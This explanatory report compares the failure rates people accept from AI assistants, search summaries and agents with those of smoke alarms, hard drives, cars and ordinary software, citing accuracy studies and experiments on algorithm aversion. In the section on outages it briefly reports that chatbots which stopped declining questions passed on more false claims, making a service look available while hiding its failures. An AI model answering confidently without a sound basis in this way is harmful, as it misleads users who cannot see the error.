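# Acceptable failure rates for AI products compared with other software and consumer goods

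## What makes a failure rate acceptable?

People keep using and paying for artificial intelligence (AI) products, such as chatbots and search engines that write their own answers, even though these products often give wrong results. In early 2026 Oumi, a start-up that offers tools for building custom AI models, asked Google several thousand factual questions and found that the AI Overview, the written answer above the search results, was correct about 91% of the time. Customers would return an electric kettle that failed to boil one time in ten, but Google still shows AI Overviews, with a notice underneath that they may include mistakes.

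The comparison with a kettle is slightly unfair to Google's AI Overviews. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* (2026) reports that the test used deliberately tricky questions, each of which at least one AI model had already got wrong. Google objected that people do not search for such things, and nobody measured how often ordinary search results would have misled the same users. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that people tolerate failures in AI that they would not accept in other goods. Testing this hypothesis requires some agreement on what a failure is and what it means to accept one.

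### What counts as a failure

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) adopts for AI the definitions in the engineering standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, under which a system has failed when it can no longer do its required job, or cannot do it "within specified limits". A failure rate is then the share of uses in which a product fails, or the number of failures per unit of time or distance. To compare errors per hundred answers with crashes per million miles, we need to know how many answers or miles a user gets through.

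The main difficulty is the phrase "specified limits", because a chatbot hardly has a specification, whereas a kettle has an obvious one. Oumi's 91% success rate counts every overview that answered the question correctly. Only 39% of the overviews were correct and also made no claim that went beyond the pages they cited, so the failure rate rises from 9% to 61% on that stricter standard. In *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI scribes (software that writes up a doctor's notes from the consultation), the share of notes with a flagged error rose from 28% to 97% when only the reviewers' standard changed.

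Physical goods have a milder form of the same problem. *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* (Ahrens, 2019), a National Fire Protection Association report, found that alarms operated in 88% of the reported fires large enough to set them off. The 12% failure rate is higher than Google's on hard questions. But a missing, disconnected or dead battery accounted for about two-thirds of the failures, and a defective unit for only 5%. Defects in the alarms themselves therefore caused failures in well under 1% of these fires, compared with the 12% failure rate in actual use.

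The kind of failure also matters. A quality failure, such as a kettle that will not boil, wastes time or money or gives a bad result but injures nobody. A safety failure, such as a kettle that electrocutes its owner, injures a person or damages property. No shopper would tolerate electrocution at anything like one use in ten. Most wrong answers from a chatbot are quality failures, but a wrong answer about the dose of a medicine may be a safety failure.

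### Four meanings of "acceptable"

A failure rate can be legally acceptable, meaning that no rule forbids a product that fails that often. For AI, the law usually sets no maximum rate. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) notes that no major jurisdiction has decided what failure rates are acceptable in high-risk AI, whereas aviation has long used a standard of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

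A failure rate can be acceptable in the sense that buyers tolerate it. Revealed tolerance is the failure rate that people put up with, as shown by their use and spending. In an experiment in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), the mean bid for an AI tool was $0.27 among participants who met one error, $0.24 among those who met three and $0.21 among those who met five. Mean bids fell with more errors but stayed above zero. A known weakness of inferring acceptance from behaviour is that it assumes, as the encyclopedia entry *Acceptable Risk* puts it, that society has found a nearly optimal balance of risks and benefits "through trial and error". Buyers who do not know the failure rate, or have no alternative, have not found that balance.

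Researchers can instead ask people what failure rate they would accept. This stated tolerance may differ greatly from the rate the same people accept in practice.

Lastly, a failure rate can be politically acceptable, meaning that the public does not demand action on it. This is only loosely related to the size of the risk. *Making decisions in the face of uncertainty* (2016), a paper from New Zealand's Office of the Prime Minister's Chief Science Advisor, lists the features of a risk that provoke outrage, including involuntary exposure, unfamiliar or uncontrollable hazards, and deaths that happen all at once instead of one by one.

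One product can pass some of these tests and fail others. A battery-only smoke alarm in a newly built American home fails the legal test, because building codes have for years required alarms in new homes to run on mains power with a battery as backup. It passes with buyers: Ahrens reports that among homes less than five years old with smoke alarms, 30% had battery-only ones. Stated tolerance would presumably be low, because battery alarms stayed silent in 19% of the fires that should have triggered them, and few people would agree to that figure if told it. Yet there is little outcry. Fires in which an alarm should have sounded and did not killed about 440 people a year, but the deaths were scattered across separate houses and nights, the pattern that draws the least attention. By contrast, Galactica, a language model for scientific writing that Meta released in late 2022, was legal to release,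 but Meta shut it down quickly because its output was so poor.

### A rule for one user

Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, argued that there is no general answer to what failure rate a sensible person should accept, because people choose between courses of action and do not accept risks in isolation. A driver who overtakes a slow car accepts a higher risk in order to arrive earlier, but may refuse a much smaller risk that brings no benefit.

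For a product, that thought leads to a simple rule. A product is worth using if the value of its successes exceeds its price, the cost of checking its output and the expected loss from errors that nobody catches. Write *p* for the failure rate per use, *V* for the value of a success, *P* for the price per use, *C* for the cost of checking, *m* for the share of failures that checking misses, and *L* for the loss from each missed failure. The condition is

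(1 − *p*)*V* > *P* + *C* + *pmL*

and a little rearranging gives the highest failure rate worth accepting:

*p* < (*V* − *P* − *C*) / (*V* + *mL*)

Suppose an AI assistant drafts business letters and makes a serious mistake in 12 drafts out of 100, the rate at which Ahrens found that smoke alarms failed to sound. (The other figures here are invented.) A good draft saves the writer an hour, worth $60. The subscription costs $1 a draft and checking costs $10. Checking catches ten of the twelve bad drafts, which the writer discards and rewrites by hand, as she would have done without the assistant. The other two go out, and each costs $300 in apologies and corrections. Over a hundred drafts, the good ones are worth $5,280, while the subscription, checking and missed mistakes cost $1,700. She should keep the assistant, and should do so at any failure rate below about 45% if checking catches the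 same share of mistakes.

That generous limit depends on her being able to see most of the mistakes and undo the rest for $300. In the table, these two conditions change one at a time. Where checking is useless, she saves the $10 and sends every draft unchecked.

| Result of a missed mistake | Can the writer spot mistakes? | Highest failure rate worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| $300 to put right | Five in six | 45% of drafts |
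| $300 to put right | No | 16% of drafts |
| Loses a client worth $30,000 for good | Five in six | 1% of drafts |
| Loses a client worth $30,000 for good | No | 0.2% of drafts |

So the same software, at the same 12%, is a bargain for one writer and a menace to another.

The smoke alarm belongs at the bottom of such a table. When there is no fire, its owner can't tell a broken alarm from a working one, and nobody can undo the harm if it fails during a fire. Ahrens counted 5.7 deaths per 1,000 reported home fires where an alarm operated and 12.3 where there was no alarm or it failed. Homes without working alarms differ in other ways, so the alarm probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If it did, and a life is valued at $10 million, an alarm that failed in a fire would cost $66,000 on average. At a failure rate of 12%, the loss would be about $7,900 per fire. To match the $6 per draft that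 the writer loses to missed mistakes, the alarm could fail in only one of every 11,000 fires.

Real alarms do far worse, but people are still right to own them. A household with a dead alarm is no worse off than one with none, unless it trusted the alarm and took less care, so almost any alarm is better than none. An unreliable alarm compares badly only with a more reliable one. Mains-powered alarms worked in 94% of fires and battery-powered ones in 81%, and by the same calculation that difference is worth about $8,600 per fire. With some 355,000 reported home fires a year among roughly 125 million US households, that comes to about $25 per household per year. This amount probably justifies wiring in an alarm while the ceiling is still open but may not justify tearing out a finished ceiling to do it, and the rules in the codes are much the same.

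Whether people accept a risk depends partly on the alternatives. The Open University, in teaching material on risk, lists reversible consequences as a factor that makes a risk more acceptable, and having other ways to reach the same end as one that makes it less acceptable. Fischhoff notes that Britain's Health and Safety Executive prefers the word "tolerable" for risks that people accept only until a better trade-off is available. Much of the apparent acceptance of AI errors may be this kind of temporary tolerance.

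### The price of checking

The cost of checking is probably the term in the rule that most separates AI from household goods, since nobody checks a kettle. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that chatbots and image generators found a market early because people can judge their output at a glance. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a study of 774 cases of AI in use, gives the example of speech recognition. A rough transcript is good enough for voicemail, where the listener can guess the garbled word, but useless for a court record. The study puts legal motions drafted with ChatGPT among the high-risk uses, because a lawyer has to read the whole document and look up each citation in case it is invented, which takes up the time saved. In the rule's terms, *C* has grown until it equals *V*, and no failure rate is low enough to make a checked draft worthwhile. *The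 Checking Problem* (2026) makes the same distinction within regulated firms. A tool that extracts fields from forms is worthwhile even if staff review every output, but a tool for judgement-heavy work is not.

Users decide how much to check based on how often they think the product fails. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who minimises total time, including time lost later to missed errors. If an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten to repair and 600 to undo if missed, checking saves time only when more than about 0.85% of drafts are defective. Above that threshold, the worker lets through errors at the same rate of about 0.85% whether the model is wrong in 2% of drafts or 20%, because she checks a worse model's drafts for longer. While the error rate stays above the threshold, improving the model saves her time but doesn't make her finished work more accurate.

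All of this assumes she knows the failure rate. Lijo tested what happens when a reviewer doesn't, using AI reviewers that checked nine figures in each brief against company filings. When the instructions understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and passed a wrong one in 22.5% of briefs, instead of none. People may not behave the same way, but they have the same incentive, since a user who believes that a product hardly ever fails has good reason not to check its work. That belief is hard to justify, because showing with 95% confidence that a model is under the 0.85% threshold would require auditing 352 drafts and finding no error in any of them.

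### Losses that fall on others, and four hypotheses

The letter-writer counts only her own losses. She leaves out any harm to a recipient whom her letter misleads, so she may accept a failure rate that the people she writes to would reject. Fischhoff wanted society to use a stricter test, under which a technology is acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every person it affects, so that large gains to some cannot excuse net harm to others.

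The law has several ways of shifting losses back to whoever caused them. Negligence is liability for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care. Strict liability is liability for harm caused by a defect, however careful the maker was. A warranty is a promise about quality, made by the seller or implied by law, that the buyer can enforce. When these rules work, the maker has to take into account failures that the buyer would ignore.

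People may apply the same rule to all products and accept more errors from AI because its errors have mostly been minor, visible and easy to undo. Any special tolerance for AI would have to appear when comparing errors that are equally serious, visible and easy to undo. There are four main proposals for what might cause such a tolerance.

- **Novelty:** people are patient with a new technology and expect more of it as it ages.
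- **Probabilistic framing:** makers present errors as built into a technology that works by probabilities, and users lower their standard to match.
- **Software's legal position:** software makers have answered for fewer of their failures than makers of physical goods, and AI has inherited the arrangement.
- **Bundling:** companies sell AI inside search engines, phones and office software at one price for the whole, so a dissatisfied customer cannot stop paying for the AI alone.

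## How often do AI products fail, compared with other software and goods?

In tests since mid-2025, popular AI products answered factual questions incorrectly between about 9% and 36% of the time. Few household products fail so often. The range is wide because the testers asked different questions and defined errors differently.

### News and voting questions

One of the largest of these tests is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, carried out with the BBC. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025. The broadcasters chose 30 core questions from their audiences' real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" Journalists then graded more than 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had produced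 them.

Of the 2,709 answers to the core questions, 45% had at least one significant issue, though not necessarily a false statement. The most common fault was bad sourcing, such as a link to a page that did not support the claim. Gemini raised the average, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers. Overall, 20% of answers had significant accuracy problems, which is the closest figure to a plain error rate, and the four assistants differed little, ranging from 18% to 22%. Including the journalists' milder complaints, 81% of the answers had some problem.

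Results varied widely by subject. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant issues in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, and in 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. The EBU concedes that all news organisations make errors of this type, but the journalists did not grade human reporters' articles in the same way, so the study does not show how much worse the assistants were than a newspaper.

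The figures are also old. ChatGPT was then running on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had replaced as the default model before the study came out in October. People still quote the figures, as Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) did in July 2026. The BBC's results give some idea of the trend, since it had run a similar test in December 2024. Between the two rounds, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with significant accuracy problems from 31% to 25%. The comparison is rough because the first round used paid versions of several assistants, which probably hides some of the improvement, and the second had fewer fast-moving stories, which probably exaggerates it.

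Most of the figures for 2026 come from the American midterm elections. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), an Institute for Strategic Dialogue study, tested six models in June 2026 on ordinary voters' questions about ten states. Of 900 answers in English, 12% were outdated or inaccurate, and another 16% were correct but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline. In Spanish, 18% were outdated or inaccurate.

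Individual products varied widely around the average. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave an accurate and complete answer 89% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored between 61% and 66%. The researchers asked each question only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance. They also picked states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute, and expected the models to do worse there than in the country as a whole.

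A second study produced a similar error rate in October. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises an NPR report on the study, in which a consultancy tested seven chatbots and search tools for a non-profit called Innovating for the Public Good. Of the answers about how to vote, 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate. The testers thought that only 5.9% of answers could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline, whereas de la Fuente and her colleagues treated every outdated or inaccurate answer as potentially misleading. Claude was wrong one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that the testers had partly used an interface for software developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may be inactive. The non-profit replied that it had checked those answers against answers from the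 website and found them similar.

Forum AI graded more strictly in a study of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok published in May 2026. Nearly 36% of the chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The 36% includes long answers with only one error. If each answer contains ten claims, and each claim has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 10% of answers will contain an error.

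Newer models make fewer errors than the worst of the older results suggest. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes a test in early 2024 in which election officials and other experts rated about half of the answers to voters' questions inaccurate. GPT-4 performed best. The 2026 test used different questions and graders, but the fall from about half to 12% or 14% is too large to be explained by those differences alone. Fortune (2025) reported that AI search tools were wrong more than 60% of the time when a Columbia University team asked them to cite news articles. That March 2025 result is a poor guide to the tools people use now.

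### Search summaries

Google's AI Overviews reach people who never chose to use a chatbot. Oumi ran the same accuracy test on them twice. They scored 85% in October 2025, when they ran on Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, so moving to Gemini 3 removed about two-fifths of the errors.

Over the same months, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% in October to 56% in February, The Decoder reports. The share of Overviews that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% to about 40%. Users were more likely to get a correct answer from the summary in February than in October, but they had more trouble checking it through the links.

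A Google spokesperson quoted in The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) objected that the test "uses one AI to grade another on an old benchmark" full of errors. Oumi did use AI graders, with GPT-5 judging whether each answer was correct and Oumi's own model judging whether the sources supported it. These graders could err in either direction, so the true figure may be somewhat above or below 91%.

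The error rate may also have changed since it was measured, as Google launched Gemini 3.5 in May 2026. A product can even change during a study. In early February 2026, while researchers were collecting answers to voters' questions for States United's *AI and Elections*, Google began replacing many of its written summaries with plain lists of links. A list of links contains no answer that could be wrong, so a company can lower its error rate by answering fewer questions.

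Hardly any of these tests compare the summaries with what users would have read otherwise. A partial exception is a test in which NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse. On this narrow subject, a person who switched from a search engine to a chatbot would have seen fewer falsehoods.

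### Why a benchmark score is not a field failure rate

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers. Its designers usually want to distinguish good models from better ones, so they leave out questions that every model gets right. In a made-up example, 95% of what people ask a chatbot is easy and it gets 2% of that wrong, while the other 5% is hard and it gets 30% of that wrong. Its users would see a failure rate of 3.4%, but its failure rate on a benchmark of only the hard questions would be 30%.

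Benchmarks can also make a product look too good. In *Humans are very reliable agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, alyssavance (2022) argued that benchmarks measure average performance, whereas society judges drivers and pilots on their worst moments. The top models of the time read handwritten digits with 99.9% accuracy on a test of 10,000 images. That is too few images to distinguish a system that fails once in 100,000 uses from one that fails once in a billion, which is the difference that matters for heavy machinery.

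The election and news studies come closer to ordinary use than SimpleQA, the benchmark of deliberately tricky questions that Oumi used, but they still don't measure failures in actual use. De la Fuente and her colleagues collected most of their answers through the developer API instead of the consumer app, and ended each conversation after one question. Real users ask follow-up questions, which may expose a mistake or lead to another.

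Measuring a true field failure rate would require a random sample of the questions people actually asked and the answers they saw. AI companies have access to those conversations. Anthropic told NPR that requests for advice on whom or what to vote for appeared in about 0.01% of a sample of American Claude conversations in late September 2026. A company that can count these requests could presumably also have experts grade a sample of the replies.

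### Agents and outages

The failure rate of AI agents, which take actions instead of only answering, depends heavily on the length of the task. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, tested this with software tasks that they had also timed people doing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of early 2025, succeeded about half the time on tasks that took a skilled person just under an hour, and 80% of the time on tasks that took about 15 minutes. Those lengths are out of date, since newer agents often finish work that would take a person a day or more. But an agent that fails 50% of the time on one set of tasks may still fail 20% of the time on shorter ones, so a buyer needs to know which set resembles her own work. Errors can also build up from one step to the next, which makes long tasks even harder.

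Companies that rent out computing power usually describe reliability as uptime, the share of time a service is available. Amazon's *Compute Service Level Agreement* promises 99.99% uptime each month for servers that a customer spreads across a region, which allows about four minutes of downtime in 30 days. This figure is a target rather than a measurement of actual uptime, and customers can claim a credit if Amazon misses it.

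The same measure is much less useful for a chatbot, because a chatbot that gives a wrong answer is still "up". A service can even look more available by answering when it should decline, which replaces a failure users can see with one they can't. The EBU cites NewsGuard's finding that chatbots declined to answer 31% of questions about false claims in the news in August 2024 and none in August 2025. NewsGuard thought this was one reason the chatbots gave out more false information.

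### Goods and ordinary software

Measured failure rates for physical goods are often higher than people might guess. The storage company Backblaze reported in *Backblaze Drive Stats for 2024* that the hard drives in its data centres failed at a rate of 1.57% a year. J.D. Power's *2025 U.S. Vehicle Dependability Study*, a survey of owners of three-year-old cars, found 202 problems per 100 vehicles, though it counts a phone that won't connect to the dashboard as a problem, just as it does a broken gearbox.

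Failures that kill people are rarer by many orders of magnitude. According to alyssavance, the United States has about one traffic death per 100 million miles, and before the pandemic there were only a handful of fatal crashes in some 40 million commercial flights each year. Aviation's design standard of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is stricter still, but it is a target for aircraft systems and excludes most pilot errors.

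Ordinary software compares less favorably with AI products than consumer goods do. By mid-November 2026, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities for the year, which are flaws that an attacker could use. That is over twice the total for 2025, according to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, from the French technology site Clubic (2026). Microsoft alone fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026).

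Neither number is a failure rate, because neither is divided by a number of uses. The surge also comes mostly from finding more flaws, and the security firm VulnCheck credits AI for most of it. Many of those flaws had presumably been in products for years while their owners thought the products worked well. For most purposes they did, since attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities. Buyers of ordinary software therefore put up with many faults, but most cause no trouble until somebody looks for them, whereas a chatbot's errors turn up when someone asks it an ordinary question.

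### What a common unit hides

The table gives each rate in its original unit.

| Product | What counts as a failure | Failure rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four AI assistants, news questions | Significant accuracy problem | 20 per 100 answers | EBU, mid-2025 |
| Six AI models, voting questions in English | Outdated or inaccurate answer | 12 per 100 answers | de la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 |
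| Google AI Overviews, hard factual questions | Wrong answer | 9 per 100 answers | The Decoder, February 2026 |
| Home smoke alarms | No alarm in a fire large enough to set it off | 12 per 100 fires | Ahrens, 2019 |
| Data-centre hard drives | Drive fails | 1.57 per 100 drives per year | Backblaze, 2024 |
| Three-year-old cars | Any problem that the owner reports | 202 per 100 cars | J.D. Power, 2025 |
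| Rented cloud servers | Service unavailable | At most 0.01% of each month (promised) | Amazon |
| US road traffic | Death | About 1 per 100 million miles | alyssavance, 2022 |
| Aircraft systems | Catastrophic failure | At most 1 per billion flight hours (target) | Aviation design standard |

Converting any two of these to a common unit requires an assumption about use, and that assumption can largely determine the result. To compare drivers with AI models, alyssavance guessed that a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, which gives one fatal mistake per 10 billion decisions. A commenter, ArthurB, objected that most of those decisions are not matters of life and death, because the driver can correct a bad one with the next. Counting only the decisions that could kill someone would make drivers look much less reliable, even though the number of deaths would be the same.

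AI Overviews and hard drives are fairer to compare, because most of their failures injure nobody. Suppose someone asks Google ten factual questions a day and reads the Overview each time. At the rate in the table, she will read about 330 wrong answers a year. Her hard drive, if it is as reliable as Backblaze's, will fail about once in 64 years. Per year of use, the Overviews fail about 21,000 times as often. Her questions are probably easier than Oumi's, but even if only 1% of the answers were wrong, the ratio would be above 2,000.

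That ratio doesn't account for severity. If a dead drive costs her $500 in lost files and a replacement, her expected loss is about $8 a year. The 330 wrong answers would cost her as much if each did 2.4 cents' worth of damage, but many do none. In one error that The Decoder describes, an Overview said that the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987, when the right year was 1986. An error about the voter registration deadline could do more harm than hundreds of errors like that one.

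It also leaves out whether she notices. The owner of a dead drive usually finds out when the computer won't start, and can turn to a backup if she has one. A wrong AI answer looks the same as a right one. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Journalists in the EBU study said that checking a single answer thoroughly could take several hours. The result of a check may not hold the next time someone asks the same question. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, and found a handful of clear failures to answer consistently.

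Finally, a yearly average doesn't show whether failures happen at the same time. Among a million drives like Backblaze's, about 43 would fail on an average day, mostly for unrelated reasons, and their owners could replace them without anyone else noticing. But AI products can make the same mistake at the same time. Within three days in late May 2025, weeks after Pope Francis had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him, three companies' products, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, all told EBU testers that Francis was still pope. A user who doubted one of them and asked another could easily have taken the second answer as confirmation.

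Ordinary software has this weakness too. A flaw in a version of Windows is present in every copy, but Microsoft can repair them all with one update. An AI company can also correct its model for everyone if somebody notices the error in time, which may mean within days when a voting deadline is near. If 6% of voters each got a wrong answer about something different, some of the mistakes would not matter, but if the 6% were everyone who had asked about one state's registration deadline, all of them could miss it.

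## Do people accept more errors from AI than from people or other machines?

Many experiments have tested whether people accept more errors from AI by keeping the mistake the same and changing who or what made it. Most compare AI with a human, and the results conflict. When asked what failure rate is acceptable, people tend to name a lower rate for AI than for a person, or about the same one. After a mistake has happened, they are harsher on AI in some experiments and more lenient in others. Usage is weaker evidence. Many people keep using AI products that are wrong one time in ten, but they may not notice the errors, or may find the product worth having anyway.

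### The failure rates people say they would accept

When a hospital in Copenhagen introduced an AI system that looks for osteoarthritis in knee X-rays, the system got its first patient wrong. The team had spent almost a year planning the project but had not settled what error rate would be acceptable. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) describe asking staff of the radiology department this question at a morning conference. On average, the 44 people whose answers they analysed would accept errors in 11.3% of knee reports by humans but only 6.8% of reports by AI.

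Human readers disagree with experts in 10% to 14% of such cases, and the algorithm made errors in 13% of cases in an earlier test. The staff were therefore willing to accept roughly this error rate from their colleagues but not from the algorithm.

The poll was small and informal. Lenskjold and colleagues left out one person, who would have accepted a 30% error rate from humans and 80% from AI. Including that person raises the averages to about 11.7% for humans and 8.4% for AI, which narrows the gap. Everyone answered the question about humans immediately before the one about AI, which may have encouraged them to give different numbers.

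A much larger survey avoided that problem. For *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021) questioned a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany. Interviewers asked, for example, how many of 100 insolvent people the credit agency Schufa would wrongly rate as solvent, and how many such mistakes would be acceptable at most. Other questions covered predictions of whether an offender would commit another crime, whether an applicant suited a job and whether someone lived healthily. On average, respondents thought computer programs got about 20% to 30% of these cases wrong, but would accept only 5% to 7%.

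Real programs make far more errors than that limit allows. The researchers report accuracy as a single score that combines wrongly flagging people and wrongly clearing them. If both kinds of error are equally common, Schufa's own accuracy figure corresponds to errors in about 19% of cases, and the figure for COMPAS, an American program that predicts reoffending, corresponds to about 32%. Respondents' guesses, converted in the same way, average 20% for Schufa and 25% for COMPAS. For credit scoring, respondents would accept wrongly flagging about 6% of reliable customers and missing about 5% of defaulters. Germans are thus rated by a credit score that makes about three times as many errors as they say they would accept. This is weak evidence that they tolerate those errors in practice, because landlords and lenders choose to use the score, not the people it rates.

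After the credit questions, half of the respondents answered about computer programs and the other half about human experts, such as a personnel manager. Rebitschek and colleagues found no consistent difference between the error rates that the two groups would accept. Respondents over 29 accepted one or two more errors per 100 from experts than from programs, while younger ones accepted about four more from programs. This survey is better evidence than the Danish poll because nobody rated humans and machines side by side. It suggests that the general public says it would tolerate about as many errors from one as from the other.

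Interviews with patients help explain why some people accept fewer errors from AI. In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, Viberg Johansson, Dembrower and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 women at a Swedish hospital where AI was reading mammograms alongside radiologists in a trial. The women were much more willing to accept a missed cancer from a radiologist than from the AI. They felt that it is human to make mistakes, but most expected healthcare technology to work without them, and they saw little point in introducing a machine that made errors.

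Two of the women also said that a radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited damage, while an AI system might make the same mistake systematically. That is a good reason to be stricter with AI even at the same failure rate. A few women were more lenient and said that neither humans nor AI could be right every time. The study had only 16 participants, and the interviewer asked them directly whether it would matter if a doctor or an AI missed the signs, so it is more useful for understanding the women's reasons than for estimating how common their views are.

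The preference for humans almost disappears when people have to weigh it against other things. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026) asked 181 people, most of whom had macular disease (which damages central vision), to rank 13 ways of reading their eye scans. The options differed in whether a human or an AI read the scan first, the error rate (5%, 10% or 20%), how long the result took, and whether anyone or anything checked the result. The researchers then used the rankings to work out how much each feature mattered to participants, a method called conjoint analysis.

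Participants gave 34.4% of the weight to the error rate, 33.6% to a second check, 21.1% to speed, and 10.9% to whether the reader was a human or an AI. Their average preference for the human reader was too small to distinguish from chance. They valued a check by AI almost as highly as a check by a person. Adding an AI check raised a package's score by more than cutting the error rate from 20% to 5% did, perhaps because participants assumed that the check would catch most of the errors.

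The sample was not typical of patients, since participants came mainly through a charity's newsletter and fewer than half of those who started the survey finished the ranking. Still, the study is less ambiguous than the other surveys, because a patient who reads that a human and an AI both have a 10% error rate doesn't have to guess how good the AI is. Some of the strictness in the other surveys may come from people who doubt that an AI's true error rate is as low as its makers say.

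### What people will pay for a tool that makes mistakes

Survey respondents can name a strict limit with nothing at stake, but *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, the source of the falling bids mentioned earlier, involved small sums of real money. In the study, 577 American adults saw an AI tool attempt ten diagrams from written instructions. They were randomly assigned to see it fail once, three times or five times. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each correct one.

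The bidding rules encouraged participants to bid what they thought using the tool was worth. For each diagram, the computer drew a price at random. Participants who had bid at least that much paid the drawn price and used the tool, and those who had bid less kept the money. Bidding below the tool's worth therefore could not lower the price, but it risked missing a good deal.

A natural benchmark is a risk-neutral bidder, who cares only about average winnings and expects the tool to succeed as often as it did in the demonstration. If the failure rate in the demonstration is *p*, she bids (1 − *p*) × 50 cents.

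| Failure rate in the demonstration | Mean bid | Risk-neutral bid | Mean bid as a share of the risk-neutral bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 cents | 45 cents | 60% |
| 30% | 24 cents | 35 cents | 69% |
| 50% | 21 cents | 25 cents | 84% |

Participants seemed demanding in that they bid less than the benchmark at every failure rate, with the largest discount for the best tool. But they also seemed tolerant of additional errors. Going from one failure in ten to five in ten lowered their bids by six cents, when it should have lowered them by 20.

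The comparison is rough, mainly because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool. Someone who had seen it succeed nine times with other people's instructions might reasonably expect to do worse with her own. She might also bid less because writing instructions is work, or because she dislikes gambling. Participants may have reacted weakly to errors because ten attempts are a small sample and they already had beliefs about AI. The three average bids match what we would expect if participants had thought they would succeed 39% of the time before the demonstration, and then gave what they saw only 30% of the weight. Careless bidding would also have made the averages more similar, because bids picked at random between zero and the maximum of just under 50 cents average about 25 cents whatever the failure rate.

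The researchers had expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complicated ones, since a human who can draw the hard diagram can draw the easy one. The mean bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that could be due to chance. But among participants who had seen five failures on easy diagrams, those who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid nine cents less than those who followed the subject more closely. The researchers found this pattern only in an exploratory analysis. It may arise because people who follow AI have learned that it sometimes fails at simple things, so such failures no longer alarm them.

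The experiment measures how much people will pay for an unreliable AI tool. It cannot show whether they would pay less for equally unreliable help from a human illustrator or an ordinary drawing program, because nobody bid for either.

### Algorithm aversion and later tests of it

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known experiments comparing a machine with a human. It introduced the term "algorithm aversion" for abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it does better than a human. In the paper's example, a driver takes a different route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late. She thinks little of the delay if she chose the route herself, but if her satnav chose it, she may not trust the device the next time.

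In their first experiment, 361 participants played the role of admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done. A statistical model made the same predictions. Some participants first worked through 15 practice cases and saw how accurate their own predictions, the model's or both were, while others got no such feedback. Each participant then chose whether to have their bonus based on their own predictions or the model's. The bonus paid $1 for each accurate prediction out of ten.

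Dietvorst and colleagues concluded from five experiments with about 2,400 participants that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. The model in these experiments always outperformed the humans, yet participants who had seen it at work had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat the human. People who had not seen the model make mistakes were more willing to use it, so participants were reacting to its errors rather than showing a general dislike of machines.

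The model was a simple forecasting formula, not a chatbot, and participants, unusually, had to choose once for all ten predictions. Lin's *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion* examines repeated choices. In 221,000 real decisions about insulin doses, patients used the algorithm less after it made a mistake, but this drop was smaller than the increase in their use of it after a mistake of their own. In a laboratory experiment, feedback shifted people towards humans when they made a single choice and towards the algorithm when they chose repeatedly.

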